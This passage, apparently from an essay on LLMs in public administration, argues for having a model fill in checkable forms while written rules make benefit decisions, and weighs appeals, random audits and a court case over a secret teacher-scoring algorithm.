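An office can still use an LLM to read the documents and a written rule to make the decision. The LLM fills in a form with each balance, its date and the page it came from, and the rule compares the balance on the application date with the limit. The LLM may still misread a statement, but anyone can find the error by checking the form against the page. In the benefits case, the form would show £11,200 with a date in March, and the rule would reject that balance as out of date.

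People who favor a larger role for LLMs can reply that we already accept decisions from caseworkers, who may be as wrong about their own reasons as the shoppers who chose stockings by position. The law deals with this by requiring reasons that others can check and by allowing appeals. On this view, a refusal is acceptable if it cites a rule and a document, and if a person with the power to reverse it will review the file on request.

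The reply is a good one where the reasons can be checked. Houston's school district, however, judged its teachers by scores from a private company's secret algorithm. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go forward because they had no way to verify that their scores were right.

Appeals also miss most errors if few people use them. Suppose an office refuses 10,000 claims a year and 4% of the refusals, or 400, are wrong. If one in ten of the people wrongly refused appeals and wins, the office corrects 40 errors and leaves 360, which it would have to look for itself. A random check of 300 refusals would find about 12 wrong ones, enough to show there is a problem and perhaps what the errors have in common.

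The reply is weakest for decisions that involve judgement, because a model can write legally sound reasons for either side of a hard case, as models did with the split appeals cases. If the reasons are sound, an appeal can't detect that the choice of side was arbitrary, so there is a good argument for letting an LLM organise the file in such cases but not recommend the outcome.
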